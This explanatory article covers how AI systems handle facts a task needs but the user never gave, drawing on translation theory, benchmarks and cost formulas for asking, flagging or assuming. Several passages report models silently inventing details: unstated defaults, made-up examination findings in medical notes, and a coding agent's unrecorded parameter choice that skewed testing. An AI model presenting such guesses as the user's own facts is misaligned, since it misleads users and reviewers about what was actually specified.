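# When a task requires facts the input does not give: how AI systems should respond

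## Outputs that must say what the input does not

A language model often receives a task that it cannot complete without a fact the user has left out. A Spanish translation usually has to specify whether a nurse is a man or a woman, and a restaurant booking needs a party size, even if the user mentioned neither. A missing fact is one that the output must state or act on but the input does not supply. Some models ask for it, and others guess without saying so. The difference matters because someone who reads only the output usually cannot tell which parts came from the user and which from the model.

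The linguist Roman Jakobson described this problem in human translation in 1959, in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation*. His example was translating the English sentence "I hired a worker" into Russian. The verb is *nanyal* if the speaker completed the hiring and *nanimal* if the speaker leaves open whether it was completed. The worker is *rabotnika* if a man and *rabotnitsu* if a woman. That makes four possible Russian sentences, and the English doesn't indicate which one is right. Jakobson remarked that an English speaker might well find the question about the worker's sex irrelevant or indiscreet, but a Russian speaker has to answer it to finish the sentence.

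Jakobson concluded that languages "differ essentially in what they must convey and not in what they may ...". He was following the anthropologist Franz Boas, who had observed that the grammar of a language determines which aspects of an experience its speakers have to express. An English speaker can say that a worker was a woman but doesn't have to, so someone translating into a language that requires the worker's gender may have to supply it. The same problem arises in translation into English. Finnish has one pronoun, *hän*, for "he" and "she", and as *Translate With Care* (2025) points out, a translator into English may have to choose a gender that the source never gave. Jakobson added that a translation loses less when the message has a richer context, and the surrounding text often does settle the matter, but the hard cases remain where it does not.

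Like grammar, code that has to run can require details the input does not give. Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicate customers from a list, where duplicates are records with the same email address. The user has not said what to do if two duplicates have different phone numbers, but the program will still handle that case in some way. Storing the records in a Python dictionary keyed by email address will keep the later record, while looping through the list and skipping any address that has already appeared will keep the earlier one. Stopping with an error is also a behaviour the user did not ask for.

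Required fields, like Russian verb endings, can make a model state something the input does not. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and operates other software through tool calls, which are structured requests with named fields that the model writes and a program carries out. Suppose a user tells an agent to book a table at Rossi's for Friday at eight. The booking tool requires a party size, which must be a whole number from 1 to 12. None of those numbers means "the user did not say", so every call the tool accepts must specify a number of people.

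Templates put less pressure on a model to supply missing facts, and the pressure is easier to miss. Suppose a warehouse supervisor dictates, "A pallet came down in aisle four this morning, we've cleared it," and the company's incident report has a fixed heading for "Injuries". A model that writes "None" there has stated something the supervisor never said, much as models have invented examination findings for medical notes. Leaving the space empty can also mislead, because a manager who sees nothing under "Injuries" will probably assume that nobody was hurt. Unlike the booking tool, though, this template would accept the words "not stated".

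### Forced commitment

These cases are all forced commitments, meaning that any normal output of the required form settles a missing fact one way or another. The definition is limited to normal outputs because there is often a way to leave the fact open, though the result is less natural or less precise. Jakobson also discusses translating "She has brothers" into a language that has one form for exactly two and another for more than two. The translator can pick a form, or can write the equivalent of "She has either two or more than two brothers", which is faithful but which hardly anyone would say. Languages with many obligatory choices also have standard, less clumsy ways of weakening them, as Zaefferer (1995) noted in *Sum*, on a mailing list for linguists.

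A system need not resolve an ambiguity in its input if the output can keep the same ambiguity. Emele and Dorna (1998), in *Ambiguity Preserving Machine Translation using Packed Representations*, called this a preservable ambiguity. Their example is the German *wir treffen die Kollegen in Berlin*, which can mean that the meeting will be in Berlin or that the colleagues live there. "We will meet the colleagues in Berlin" has the same two meanings, so a translator into English need not choose between them. Their proposed design holds both readings in one structure, with a variable for whether "in Berlin" belongs to the meeting or to the colleagues, and carries that variable through translation without giving it a value. This fails in Japanese, which uses the particle *de* to mark the place of the meeting and *no* to attach Berlin to the colleagues. The system then has to produce both versions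 and leave the choice to a later step or a human translator.

The German sentence is the same in both cases, so forced commitment depends on the form of the output as well as the input, and it cannot be detected from the input alone.

Translators also resolve ambiguities that the target language would let them keep. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected". They argue that if the target language has a natural wording that is equally vague about whose proposal it was, a faithful translator uses it. They call making the proposal Mohan's without evidence from the context an "unsupported semantic commitment".

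Research on clarifying questions separates ambiguity from underspecification, which are easily confused. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) describes a task as a set of variables, some constraints that link them, and a target variable to solve for. It calls a request semantically ambiguous if its wording fits several such problems, and underspecified if the problem is clear but the known values do not determine the target. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, the number she has now is *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, where *x*₁ is 1, but *y* cannot be found without *x*₀. Variables whose values would together determine the target form a sufficient set. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses *k* for the size of the smallest such set, which is the number of facts jointly missing. By Jakobson's count, *k* is 2 for the Russian sentence. Either kind of gap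 can force a commitment, because a system that has to enter a single value in a field cannot determine it from Ravi's sentence, which is ambiguous, or from Janet's, which is underspecified.

The other common confusion is with ordinary ignorance. A model that gives the wrong capital of Australia has made an error about something it could have known, and better training can fix it. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, contrast this with the question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", where the answer depends on the country and the user has not named one. A model with every release date in the world memorised would still lack the country. This kind of uncertainty, they write, cannot be "trained away". (A chatbot can at least list several dates. A database field that holds one date turns the same question into a forced commitment.)

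Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, put the distinction into mathematics. They measure uncertainty as the expected loss of a prediction and split it into three parts:

expected loss = specification + epistemic + residual aleatoric

Specification uncertainty is how much the best achievable expected loss would fall if the user revealed exactly what they meant. Epistemic uncertainty is the extra loss of the actual model compared with the best possible model given the same input. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss that would remain for a perfect model even after the user had clarified everything.

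Suppose a clinic's message mentions "the nurse", and nine in ten of the clinic's nurses are women. The best forecast of the correct Spanish word gives *enfermera* a probability of 0.9. If the loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, that forecast has an expected loss of 0.47 bits. All of this loss is specification uncertainty, since it drops to zero once someone says which nurse is meant. An overconfident model that gives *enfermera* a probability of 0.99 has an expected loss of 0.68 bits. Better training could remove the additional 0.21 bits, which are epistemic uncertainty, but only information about the nurse can remove the other 0.47.

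### Six responses to one sentence

Translating "The nurse will call you" into Spanish can show what a system can do about a missing fact. The nurse is *el enfermero* if a man and *la enfermera* if a woman. "Call" could mean telephone or summon, but *llamar* covers both, so the system doesn't have to choose between them. "You" is harder to translate because Spanish distinguishes formal from informal address and one person from several. We can assume for now that the context shows the clinic is writing to one patient, whom it addresses informally as *te*. Then only the nurse's sex is missing.

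| Response | What the system does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Asks the user for the missing fact, before or during the work | "Is the nurse a man or a woman?" |
| Hedge | Words the output so that it leaves the fact open | *El personal de enfermería te llamará* ("The nursing staff will call you") |
| Flagged assumption | Picks a value and tells the reader that it assumed it | *La enfermera te llamará*, with the note "This assumes that the nurse is a woman; for a man, write *El enfermero*" |
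| Silent default | Picks a value and presents it as if the user had given it | *La enfermera te llamará* |
| Alternatives | Gives a complete output for each plausible value, and the user picks | *La enfermera te llamará* (a woman) or *El enfermero te llamará* (a man) |
| Leaving blank | Omits the value or writes a visible placeholder | *[nurse, sex not stated] te llamará* |

The flagged assumption and the silent default contain the same Spanish sentence, which may well be true. Gain and colleagues point out that when the target language forces a choice, several translations can be equally compatible with the source. But the silent default misleads readers into thinking the clinic stated the nurse's sex. Silent defaults are also hard to notice in one's own work. Russian past-tense verbs agree with the sex of the speaker, and both forms Jakobson gives in his example, *nanyal* and *nanimal*,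 are masculine. He assumed, without remarking on it, that the "I" who hired the worker was a man. If the speaker's sex is also unknown, *k* is 3 and there are eight possible Russian sentences. Translation software has long filled such gaps by what *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) calls "guessing" from the statistics of its training data, and researchers have since measured which gender it tends to guess.

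The hedge in the table is ordinary Spanish. The health research institute IIS La Fe recommends *el personal de enfermería* in place of *las enfermeras* in its guide to inclusive language. But the hedge is a little less exact than the English, since a patient who expects a call from one particular nurse now reads that the staff will call. Hedges can also stray too far from the source. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024) gives translators instructions for a sentence that begins "I have friends that are", where Spanish has *amigos* and *amigas*. A translator could avoid the choice by writing about "friendships", but the instructions rule this out on the grounds that the source would have used that word if that had been the meaning. They require every version that the source allows, which the table calls alternatives.

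If the clinic might be addressing the patient formally, the pronoun could also be *lo* for a man or *la* for a woman, and with two words for the nurse, there are already six possible sentences. Some speakers would say *le llamará* to a patient of either sex, which leaves the patient's sex unstated, but how it sounds depends on the listener. In a study of *llamar* in Mexican Spanish, Vargas Manzano (2022) notes that the pronoun used with this verb varies even outside the regions where *le* commonly replaces *lo*.

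Systems can also combine responses. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which the system answers from a collection of documents, gives example replies to underspecified questions. When the user could mean only two or three things, the reply describes each and then asks which one the user meant. The benchmark calls this "hedging", but by the definitions in the table it is closer to alternatives followed by a clarifying question. The literature has no settled vocabulary for these responses. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that earlier work also counted refusal among the common responses, but a system that refuses avoids the commitment by abandoning the task.

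Leaving a blank works better in a form than in a sentence. The placeholder in the table is useful only if someone fills it in before the message is sent. The translation can also omit the subject, because Spanish verbs don't need one. *Te llamará* avoids specifying the nurse's sex but loses the fact that a nurse will call.

The clarifying question is the last of the six options and the only one that can bring in the missing fact. It works only if someone is there to answer and knows the answer. The receptionist who typed the message may not know which nurse is on duty. In a non-interactive setting, such as a program that sends text to a model and reads back the result, nobody can answer. When someone can answer, a system may over-ask, by requesting facts that it already has or that make no difference, or under-ask, by going ahead without a fact that it needs. Kirchhof and colleagues describe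 the extremes: a system that asks until the user loses interest, one that asks nothing and gives a vague or very long answer to cover every possibility, and one that fills the gap from its own expectations without saying so. Developers who train or test an agent's questions often have no person available to answer them, so they use a simulated user, a language model that plays the user's part.

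## Finding the missing fact before choosing a response

A system can choose among these six responses only after it notices that a fact is missing. To find missing facts, it can list everything the output will commit to and check each item against the request, the conversation and any files. It can then try to look up the items it didn't find there, and test whether different values for any that remain would change the result. *HiL Bench*, a benchmark for agents, describes experienced engineers handling a vague specification in much the same way: they first work out which gaps they can resolve alone.

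Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Book Rossi's for the team dinner on Friday at eight." The assistant can read the user's calendar and browse the web. Its list of the facts it needs starts with the booking tool's fields, but a booking can also commit the user to something the tool has no field for, such as a deposit.

| What the booking commits to | What the assistant finds | Still open? |
|---|---|---|
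| Restaurant | The request names Rossi's, and the website lists only one branch | No |
| Date and time | The calendar has the dinner this Friday at 8 p.m. | No |
| Contact details | The user's profile has a name and phone number | No |
| Indoors or terrace | The request doesn't mention it, but the website says the terrace is closed for the winter | No |
| Party size | The invitation went to nine people, including the user; seven have accepted, one has declined, and Martin hasn't replied | Seven or eight |
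| Deposit | The website asks for one from groups of eight or more | Depends on party size |

The assistant then compares a booking for seven with a booking for eight. An eighth person means a deposit, so the missing fact changes the result. Because of its search, the assistant only needs to ask whether Martin is coming. If it had stopped at the empty party-size field, it would have asked "How many people?", and the user would have had to go and count.

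### Listing the open points and testing them

It helps to list the missing facts before starting the work. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) built programming tasks that each left one decision open. On ten of them, a model reviewed the finished code alongside its specification and tests, looking for places where the code might depart from what the user intended. It named the open decision in 4 of 30 reviews. When the model reviewed the requirement instead, it named the decision in all 30. But these reviews produced long lists, with a median of seven points, and only 17.3% of all the points concerned the open decision. A system that asked about everything on such a list would quickly annoy its users.

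*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to shorten the list for coding agents. The method generates candidate questions, each with two plausible answers, and puts them through three checks. The first drops questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour. The second drops questions that the requirement already answers, but only if the model can cite text that supports one answer and rules out the other. This makes it harder for the model to dismiss a question just because one answer seems obvious.

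The third check runs code. Take the function that removes duplicate customers, where the user hasn't said which of two phone numbers to keep. The method writes three programs that keep the earlier record and three that keep the later one, and runs all six on the same inputs, of which there are at least seven. A list without duplicates should give the same output every time. A list with two records that share an email address but have different phone numbers should split the programs into two groups. For each answer, the method takes the output that at least two of the three programs agree on, so that a bug in one program doesn't pass for a real difference. The question survives if, for at least one input *x*,

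o_A(*x*) ≠ o_B(*x*)

where o_A and o_B are the agreed outputs under the two answers.

An example input can settle which reading is right only if the two readings give different results for it. Mitsui's procedure is similar. For each open point, it builds two throwaway programs that are meant to differ only there, and keeps an input only if the programs give different results. This produced an input that exposed the open decision in 92.5% of 40 tasks. The user can then choose between two concrete results instead of considering the question in the abstract.

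Comparing results can take much less work outside programming. For the clinic's message about the nurse, it only requires writing two one-line translations. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, likewise sorts gaps by whether they change the outcome.

Fang and colleagues measured what each check contributes by removing them one at a time, using GPT-5-mini. With all three checks, precision, the share of questions that matched one of the benchmark's key questions, was 36.2%. It fell to 31.3% without the relevance check, to 28.0% without running code, and to 26.5% without the check for questions already answered. So the simplest check, rereading the request, did the most to prevent unnecessary questions. Running code also lowered the share of key questions the method found, from 38.9% to 34.6%. It discarded some questions worth asking, probably because the test inputs had missed the difference.

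Across four models, the full method found 38.0% of the key questions, compared with 19.3% when the same models were simply prompted to ask or write code. The finished programs improved much less. The share that passed the benchmark's tests rose from 62.5% to 64.6% with GPT-5.5 and from 56.1% to 57.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some unasked questions may have had defaults that happened to suit the user, and some programs may have failed for unrelated reasons.

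A developer can save computation by running the checks only on questions the agent is about to ask. This removed between 65.7% and 96.0% of the evaluations and barely changed the quality of the questions for three of the four models, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro the combined score for precision and recall fell from 50.5% to 35.7%.

### Sampling the same request several times

Asking the model whether the request is ambiguous would be a way to detect a gap with less computation. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) tried this with programming requirements and found that models tend to flag too many as ambiguous, because they have trouble telling an ambiguous requirement from a complicated but clear one. They also had trouble locating the ambiguity. Claude 3.5, now an old model, detected 73.2% of syntactic ambiguities, but its rate for locating them was 7.9%.

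The other common approach is to generate several outputs and treat differences among them as a sign that a fact is missing. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) provided an early example for code in *ClarifyGPT*. They reasoned that programs written from a clear requirement should behave alike even if their code differs, whereas "Write a function to sort a list of elements" could produce some programs that sort upwards and others that sort downwards. Their system asked a language model for test inputs, then created more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. It then sampled several programs and ran them on all the inputs. If any outputs differed, the model compared the programs to find the source of the difference and wrote a question for the user. With ten people answering the questions, GPT-4's success rate on a set of short Python problems rose from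 71.0% to 80.8%.

ClarifyGPT has done less well on recent models. When Fang and colleagues tested it on four of them, it found 28.3% of the key questions, and only 16.6% of the questions it asked were useful. One reason is that programs can also disagree because one has a bug. Similarly, *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) points out that a model may give varied answers to a factual question because the question has several readings or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. Sampling therefore mixes what Vashurin and colleagues call specification uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty.

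*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) proposes altering the question slightly before sampling answers, and treating low agreement across the altered versions as the sign of ambiguity. The alterations have to be small because a full paraphrase can resolve the ambiguity the test is meant to detect. For example, "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out in Britain?" is a fluent rewording, but it is useless as a test because it specifies the country.

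### When every sample shares the same default

Sampling can raise false alarms that waste the user's time, but it can also miss a gap completely. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, studied a task that asks for the maximum value in a list containing integers, other numbers and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a function that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's hidden tests required the largest integer. Since the model made the same assumption in every sample, a system like ClarifyGPT would have found no disagreement and asked nothing.

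Richter and Papadakis call it "detrimental semantic collapse" when all the samples follow the same wrong interpretation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3, and found it in over 10% of tasks in MBPP, a standard set of short Python problems. On versions of MBPP that deliberately left something open, the rate could exceed 50%. "Wrong" here means that the programs failed the hidden tests, though someone could reasonably prefer the largest number to the largest integer. The detector still fails, because the samples look the same whether or not the shared assumption suits the user.

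*ConDABench* (2025), a benchmark for data analysis, offers an explanation. One interpretation usually looks slightly more likely than the others given the prompt and the training data, and a model that favours the most likely continuation will pick it every time. A small preference in the model's probabilities can therefore lead to the same interpretation in nearly every output.

Drawing more samples helps only up to a point. If a model takes the less common reading 5% of the time, five samples will all agree about 77% of the time, and ten samples about 60% of the time. Richter and Papadakis give a formula for how many matching samples are enough to conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that the model behaves differently at most a fraction ε of the time:

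*k* = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

With both δ and ε at 0.05, the number of samples, *k*, is 59. Even 59 matching programs would only show that the model has a strong tendency toward one reading, because the request could have a second reading that the model never produces.

Using different models should help more. Mitsui cites a measurement in which, on ambiguous tasks, pairs of programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, compared with 57% for pairs from different models. The form of the output may matter too. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) had a model translate each of 64 requirements for dialysis machines into formal logic five times, and used a solver to check whether the versions were equivalent. Twelve produced conflicting versions. In one case, the requirements set different thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and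 "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which threshold applied at exactly 200.

Sampling can find real gaps, so a disagreement is worth investigating, but agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing. The methods that build a program for each answer avoid the problem of shared defaults, because the model is told to follow the reading it would otherwise ignore, but they still depend on the question being on the list.

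### Giving detection to a separate agent

An agent that is busy fixing a bug may keep working when it should stop and ask. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested agents on incomplete descriptions of software issues, with a simulated user who answered questions from the full text. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested whether a second agent that looks for missing information helps. They used an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues to fix in existing codebases. A main agent explored and edited the code, while an "intent agent" followed the record of its work and decided whether the user should supply missing information. Both ran in OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents.

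The comparison with a single agent was fairly demanding. As *Ask or Assume?* describes it, the single agent also received an instruction at every turn to check for missing information and to ask if it found any. Another version told the agent that the issue was incomplete and required it to ask before doing anything else. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were:

| Setup | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
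| Incomplete issue, no questions possible | 54.8% |
| One agent writes code and checks for gaps | 61.2% |
| A separate agent checks for gaps | 69.4% |
| One agent, told that the issue is incomplete and required to ask | 70.4% |
| Full issue | 70.8% |

Splitting the work gained 8.2 percentage points over the single agent and came within 1.4 points of the result with the full issue. Forcing the agent to ask did slightly better, but that setup relied on every issue having a gap. In deployment, an agent forced to ask would bother users whose requests were complete.

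The revised abstract reports the 69.4% result for both proprietary and open-weight models. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the revised paper, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 went from 61.6% with one agent to 69.4% with two. The article also reports that with Claude, the two-agent system asked questions on 344 of the 500 issues (68.8%). It resolved 120 of the 156 issues where it asked nothing, while the agent that couldn't ask resolved 121 of them. On the other 344, the rates work out to 227 issues resolved with questions and 153 without. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from issues where the system chose to ask.

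Kimi K2.6 reached the same overall score but asked many more questions. It asked questions on 87% of the issues and averaged 8.71 on each, compared with 3.06 for Claude. With Claude, the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the work, when it had probably already settled on an approach, while the two-agent system asked most of its questions early or midway through.

It is less clear how well the design carries over to other tasks. Fang and colleagues tried it on self-contained programming problems, where it found 23.6% of the key questions, compared with 19.3% for plain prompting, but a smaller share of its questions were useful. The gain may be smaller because these problems have no codebase to explore, which leaves less of a record for a second agent to study, but nobody has tested this directly.

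### Facts that searching cannot supply

In the third step of the procedure, looking things up, an agent that finds two possible answers may keep searching for evidence to decide between them, even if only the user knows which one is right. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, DiscoBench, to study this problem in *When Search Agents Should Ask*. It has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that each take several steps of web search to answer. In each question, one to three steps contain a flaw, such as a description that fits several things or a false detail. A simulated user holds a clue for each flaw and reveals it if the agent asks the right question.

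One question refers to an award-winning game by the studio Pathea Games. Both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock* fit. More searching will turn up more facts about both games, but no web page can show which one the user means. If the agent asks, the user remembers that the game won a bronze prize at a particular indie awards event, and the agent can then search for that prize and identify *Sandrock*. If the agent guesses *Portia* instead, it can still complete the next step, which is to find the publisher of a related game, so it gets no sign that it guessed wrong.

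Tao and colleagues tested 11 models. The best, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, and 71.4% when the questions had no flaws. Without a search tool it managed 2.4%, so the benchmark requires both searching and asking. The researchers then compared what nine of the models did at 146 flawed steps that all nine had reached:

| Behaviour at the flawed step | Average success rate |
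|---|---|
| Answered without asking, after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Answered without asking, after more than three searches | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |

Eight of the nine models did worse when they searched a lot without asking than when they guessed early. Tao and colleagues think that these agents had often already found several candidates but didn't ask a question to resolve their doubt. Harder steps probably also lead to more searching, so the 4.6-point difference doesn't show that the extra searches did any harm, but they clearly didn't make up for not asking. The 93.4% is inflated because the simulated user always has a clue that resolves the problem, which a real user may have forgotten.

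Reminding the models that a question might be ambiguous made them much better at noticing flaws, but average accuracy across ten models rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Noticing a gap and asking the right question about it were also separate skills. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 94.7% of them were the right ones.

These results support a distinction between facts about the world, which a system can often search for, and facts about what the user wants or means, which it often cannot. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, draws a similar line for tool calls, between uncertainty about what the user wants and uncertainty in the model's own predictions. If a search returns several candidates that all fit the request, the agent should stop trying to find the right one and treat the choice as something only the user can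 make. DiscoBench supports this mainly for questions about what the user is referring to, because it leaves out matters of taste, such as whether someone would rather sit by the window.

The distinction doesn't always show where a fact can be found. Past bookings may record a preference, such as the user always asking for a window table. But there may be no record of a fact about the world, such as whether Martin is coming to dinner, and the user may not know it either.

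## Choosing between asking, assuming, hedging and offering alternatives

When a search doesn't settle a fact that affects the result, such as whether Martin is coming to the dinner at Rossi's, the assistant can ask, or it can book for eight and mention the assumption. The better choice depends mainly on how likely the guess is to be right and how bad a mistake would be compared with an interruption. Developers can only estimate these roughly, but rough estimates are often enough to decide.

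### The expected cost of each response

Let *p* be the probability that the default is right, and *L* the cost of an error that nobody corrects. Then the expected cost of a silent default is

silent default = (1 − *p*)*L*

A flag takes the reader a little time, *f*, whether or not the assumption is right. If it is wrong, the reader catches the error with probability *d* and fixes it at a cost of *r*. If the reader misses it, the error costs *L* as before:

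flagged assumption = *f* + (1 − *p*)(*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*)

A clarifying question costs *c*, which includes reading it, finding the answer, replying, and getting back to whatever the user was doing:

clarifying question = *c*

This last formula assumes that the user knows the answer.

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Set up a meeting with Priya at the office on Tuesday at three." The company has two offices, and eight in ten of the user's meetings are at the main one. Sending Priya to the wrong office would waste an hour. The user also hasn't said whether the room needs a screen. Eight in ten of their meetings don't need one, and a wrong guess would mean spending ten minutes finding another room. "Three" could in theory mean three in the morning, but booking the room for then by mistake would leave them without one in the afternoon and also waste ten minutes.

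Let *c* = 3, *f* = 0.2, *d* = 0.7 and *r* = 2, with all times in minutes. These numbers are invented but plausible for an office.

| Missing fact | *p* | *L* | Silent default | Flagged assumption | Question | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which office | 0.8 | 60 | 12 | 4.08 | 3 | Ask |
| Whether the room needs a screen | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 1.08 | 3 | Flag |
| Morning or afternoon | 0.99 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 3 | Default silently |

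For the office, the expected time lost with the flag is 0.2 + 0.2 × (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 60) = 4.08 minutes. Most of that comes from the 30% of errors that the reader would miss.

The assistant can choose well without precise estimates. When *p* is 0.8, a silent default is best if an error wastes less than about 3.4 minutes, a question is best if it wastes more than 42, and a flag is best in between. When an error wastes ten minutes, a question is worth asking only if the default is right less than about 36% of the time.

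An error in the estimate of *p* can do more damage. Richter and Papadakis found that a model may produce the same reading in every sample because of its own tendencies, and a system that treats this agreement as confidence will set *p* too high. If the assistant put the chance of the main office at 0.999, it would default silently and calculate an expected loss of 0.06 minutes, but if the true chance were 0.8, the expected loss would be 12 minutes.

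*L* is also easy to underestimate, because people build on a default before anyone notices it. *The model won't question your premise* (Leth, 2026) describes testing an app that tries to work out which food is causing a user's symptoms. Leth tuned the app over many rounds using invented food diaries, each with a known culprit. In every round, the culprit made the imaginary person ill about half the times they ate it. The coding agent Claude Code, not Leth, had picked that figure, and nobody had written it down. It also made the test easy, since a person who reacted that often would hardly need an app. When Leth tried a milder reaction, the earlier results no longer held. This is one developer's account, but the same thing could happen wherever later work reuses an early guess. Flagging the figure in the first round would have taken seconds, but by the last round, correcting it meant redoing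 most of the testing.

### Hedges, alternatives and blanks

A hedge can't state the wrong value, so its drawback, lost precision, doesn't depend on *p*. The reader may lose nothing, as when an English sentence uses "your nurse" instead of "she". But if the assistant invites Priya to a meeting "at our office", she has to work out which office is meant, and she probably knows less about the user's habits than the assistant does. A hedge is a good choice when the reader doesn't need the fact or already knows it.

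Offering alternatives is like asking a question and preparing for each answer in advance. The user has to read the versions and pick one, but doesn't then have to wait for the work to be done. This takes little effort for two short Spanish sentences and much more for two versions of a long report. Each further two-way choice doubles the number of versions, as with Jakobson's Russian sentences. An agent acting in the world may not be able to offer alternatives unless it can, for example, hold a room in both offices until the user chooses.

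If an AI system leaves a blank, someone has to fill it in later, and there is a risk that nobody will. An invitation marked "location to be confirmed" means sending Priya another message, but it won't send her to the wrong building. A blank is safest when the system that receives the output blocks it from being sent on until someone has filled in the missing information.

### When nobody can answer or the action is irreversible

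In a non-interactive setting, a question stops the work and gets no answer. The office's best remaining option is the flag, at 4.08 minutes, provided a person reads the output. If only a program reads it, *d* is zero, and the flag is as bad as the silent default, at 12 minutes. A blank or an error message may then be better, because a program can detect it.

OpenAI tried to make this difference explicit in an early draft of its rules for models, which survives in DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*. The draft let developers switch a setting called "interactive" on or off. The default style was chatty and included clarifying questions when the setting was on, while the model was to leave out the chat when it was off.

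The developer can often answer the question before the program runs. Suppose the program will process 1,000 records that all depend on the same unstated choice, with *p* at 0.99 and ten minutes lost for each wrong record. The expected loss from a silent default is 0.1 minutes per record, or 100 minutes over the whole run. Asking the developer beforehand would take three minutes and avoid that loss, though it would not be worthwhile for a single record.

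Sometimes a user is available but doesn't know the answer. If the assistant asks about the office, gets no useful reply, and falls back on a flagged assumption, the exchange has the drawbacks of both asking and assuming. With the numbers above, asking first is worthwhile only if the user has at least a 74% chance of knowing.

An irreversible error leaves nothing to fix, so a flag that arrives after the action can't reduce the loss. For the office, a flag would then cost 0.2 + 0.2 × 60 = 12.2 minutes, slightly more than saying nothing. The user has to see the assumption before the action, which turns the flag into a request for confirmation. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a set of release notes, ChatGPT's payment feature works this way: the user reviews the seller, items, total and card, and then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. (Some agents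 pay without confirmation.)

Irreversible errors also tend to be large. If a mistake would waste 1,000 minutes, silently assuming a default is better than asking a three-minute question only if the default is right more than 99.7% of the time. The assistant can often reduce the risk by choosing a step that the user can still undo, such as drafting an email without sending it. It can then show the user its guess while the guess is still easy to correct.

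### Estimating the value of an answer

A question is worth asking if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the time and effort of asking. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information, an idea that goes back to work by Ronald Howard and others in the 1960s. In the meeting example, the best option without an answer about the office is a flag, with an expected loss of 4.08 minutes. A correct answer would reduce that loss to zero, so it is worth 4.08 minutes, more than the three minutes it takes to ask. An answer about the screen is worth 1.08 minutes, and one about the time of day is worth 0.1 minutes.

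This is different from how much uncertainty an answer would remove. Whether Priya drinks tea or coffee may be more uncertain than which office the user means, so a system that chooses questions to reduce uncertainty might ask about the drink first.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, developed a way for a language model to estimate the value of a question without any extra training. Their method, REVOIR, starts by having the model write several hypotheses about what the user wants and score how well each fits the conversation. For the meeting, one hypothesis might be that the user means the main office, and another that they mean the branch. The model then drafts some questions. For each one, it picks a hypothesis, simulates the reply of a user who wants that, and updates the scores. It then works out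 what it would do next and rates the result against the hypotheses. Averaging over simulated replies gives the value of asking:

*V*(ask) = expected value of acting after the reply − cost of the question − cost of the reply

The system asks only if this is higher than *V*(act), the value of acting immediately. If the user can correct the result afterwards, *V*(act) also includes the value of what the system would learn from the correction.

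The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions that each have several possible meanings. A simulated user had one meaning in mind, and another model graded the final answer from 0 to 1. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the grades in 41 of 57, so the scores are informative but somewhat noisy.

When the first answer ended the conversation, REVOIR was more accurate than models that simply reasoned about what to do. Two other methods, which asked questions to reduce uncertainty, had similar accuracy, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Above a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its accuracy improved little and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the question as it stood.

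In another version of the test, the user could correct a wrong answer. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. This fits the cost formula. When a user checks every answer and can easily correct it, *d* is near 1 and *r* is small, so a guess does little harm.

The second test, ADAPT, simulates a household in which an agent carries out cooking tasks, such as making an omelette for breakfast. Each user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score is the share of those preferences that the result satisfies. The results below are for Llama-3.1-70B.

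| Method | Preferences satisfied | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, no examples of other users | 51.5% for known users, 49.5% for new ones | About one-eleventh as many as an agent that always asks, with a nearly identical score |
| REVOIR, with example users in its prompt | 58.8% for known users, 56.0% for new ones | About one-fifth as many as the trained model |
| Model trained to ask questions | About 44% | – |

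In the second row, the figure for new users is fairer, because the examples included the known users. A gain of about 12 points over the trained model is still large.

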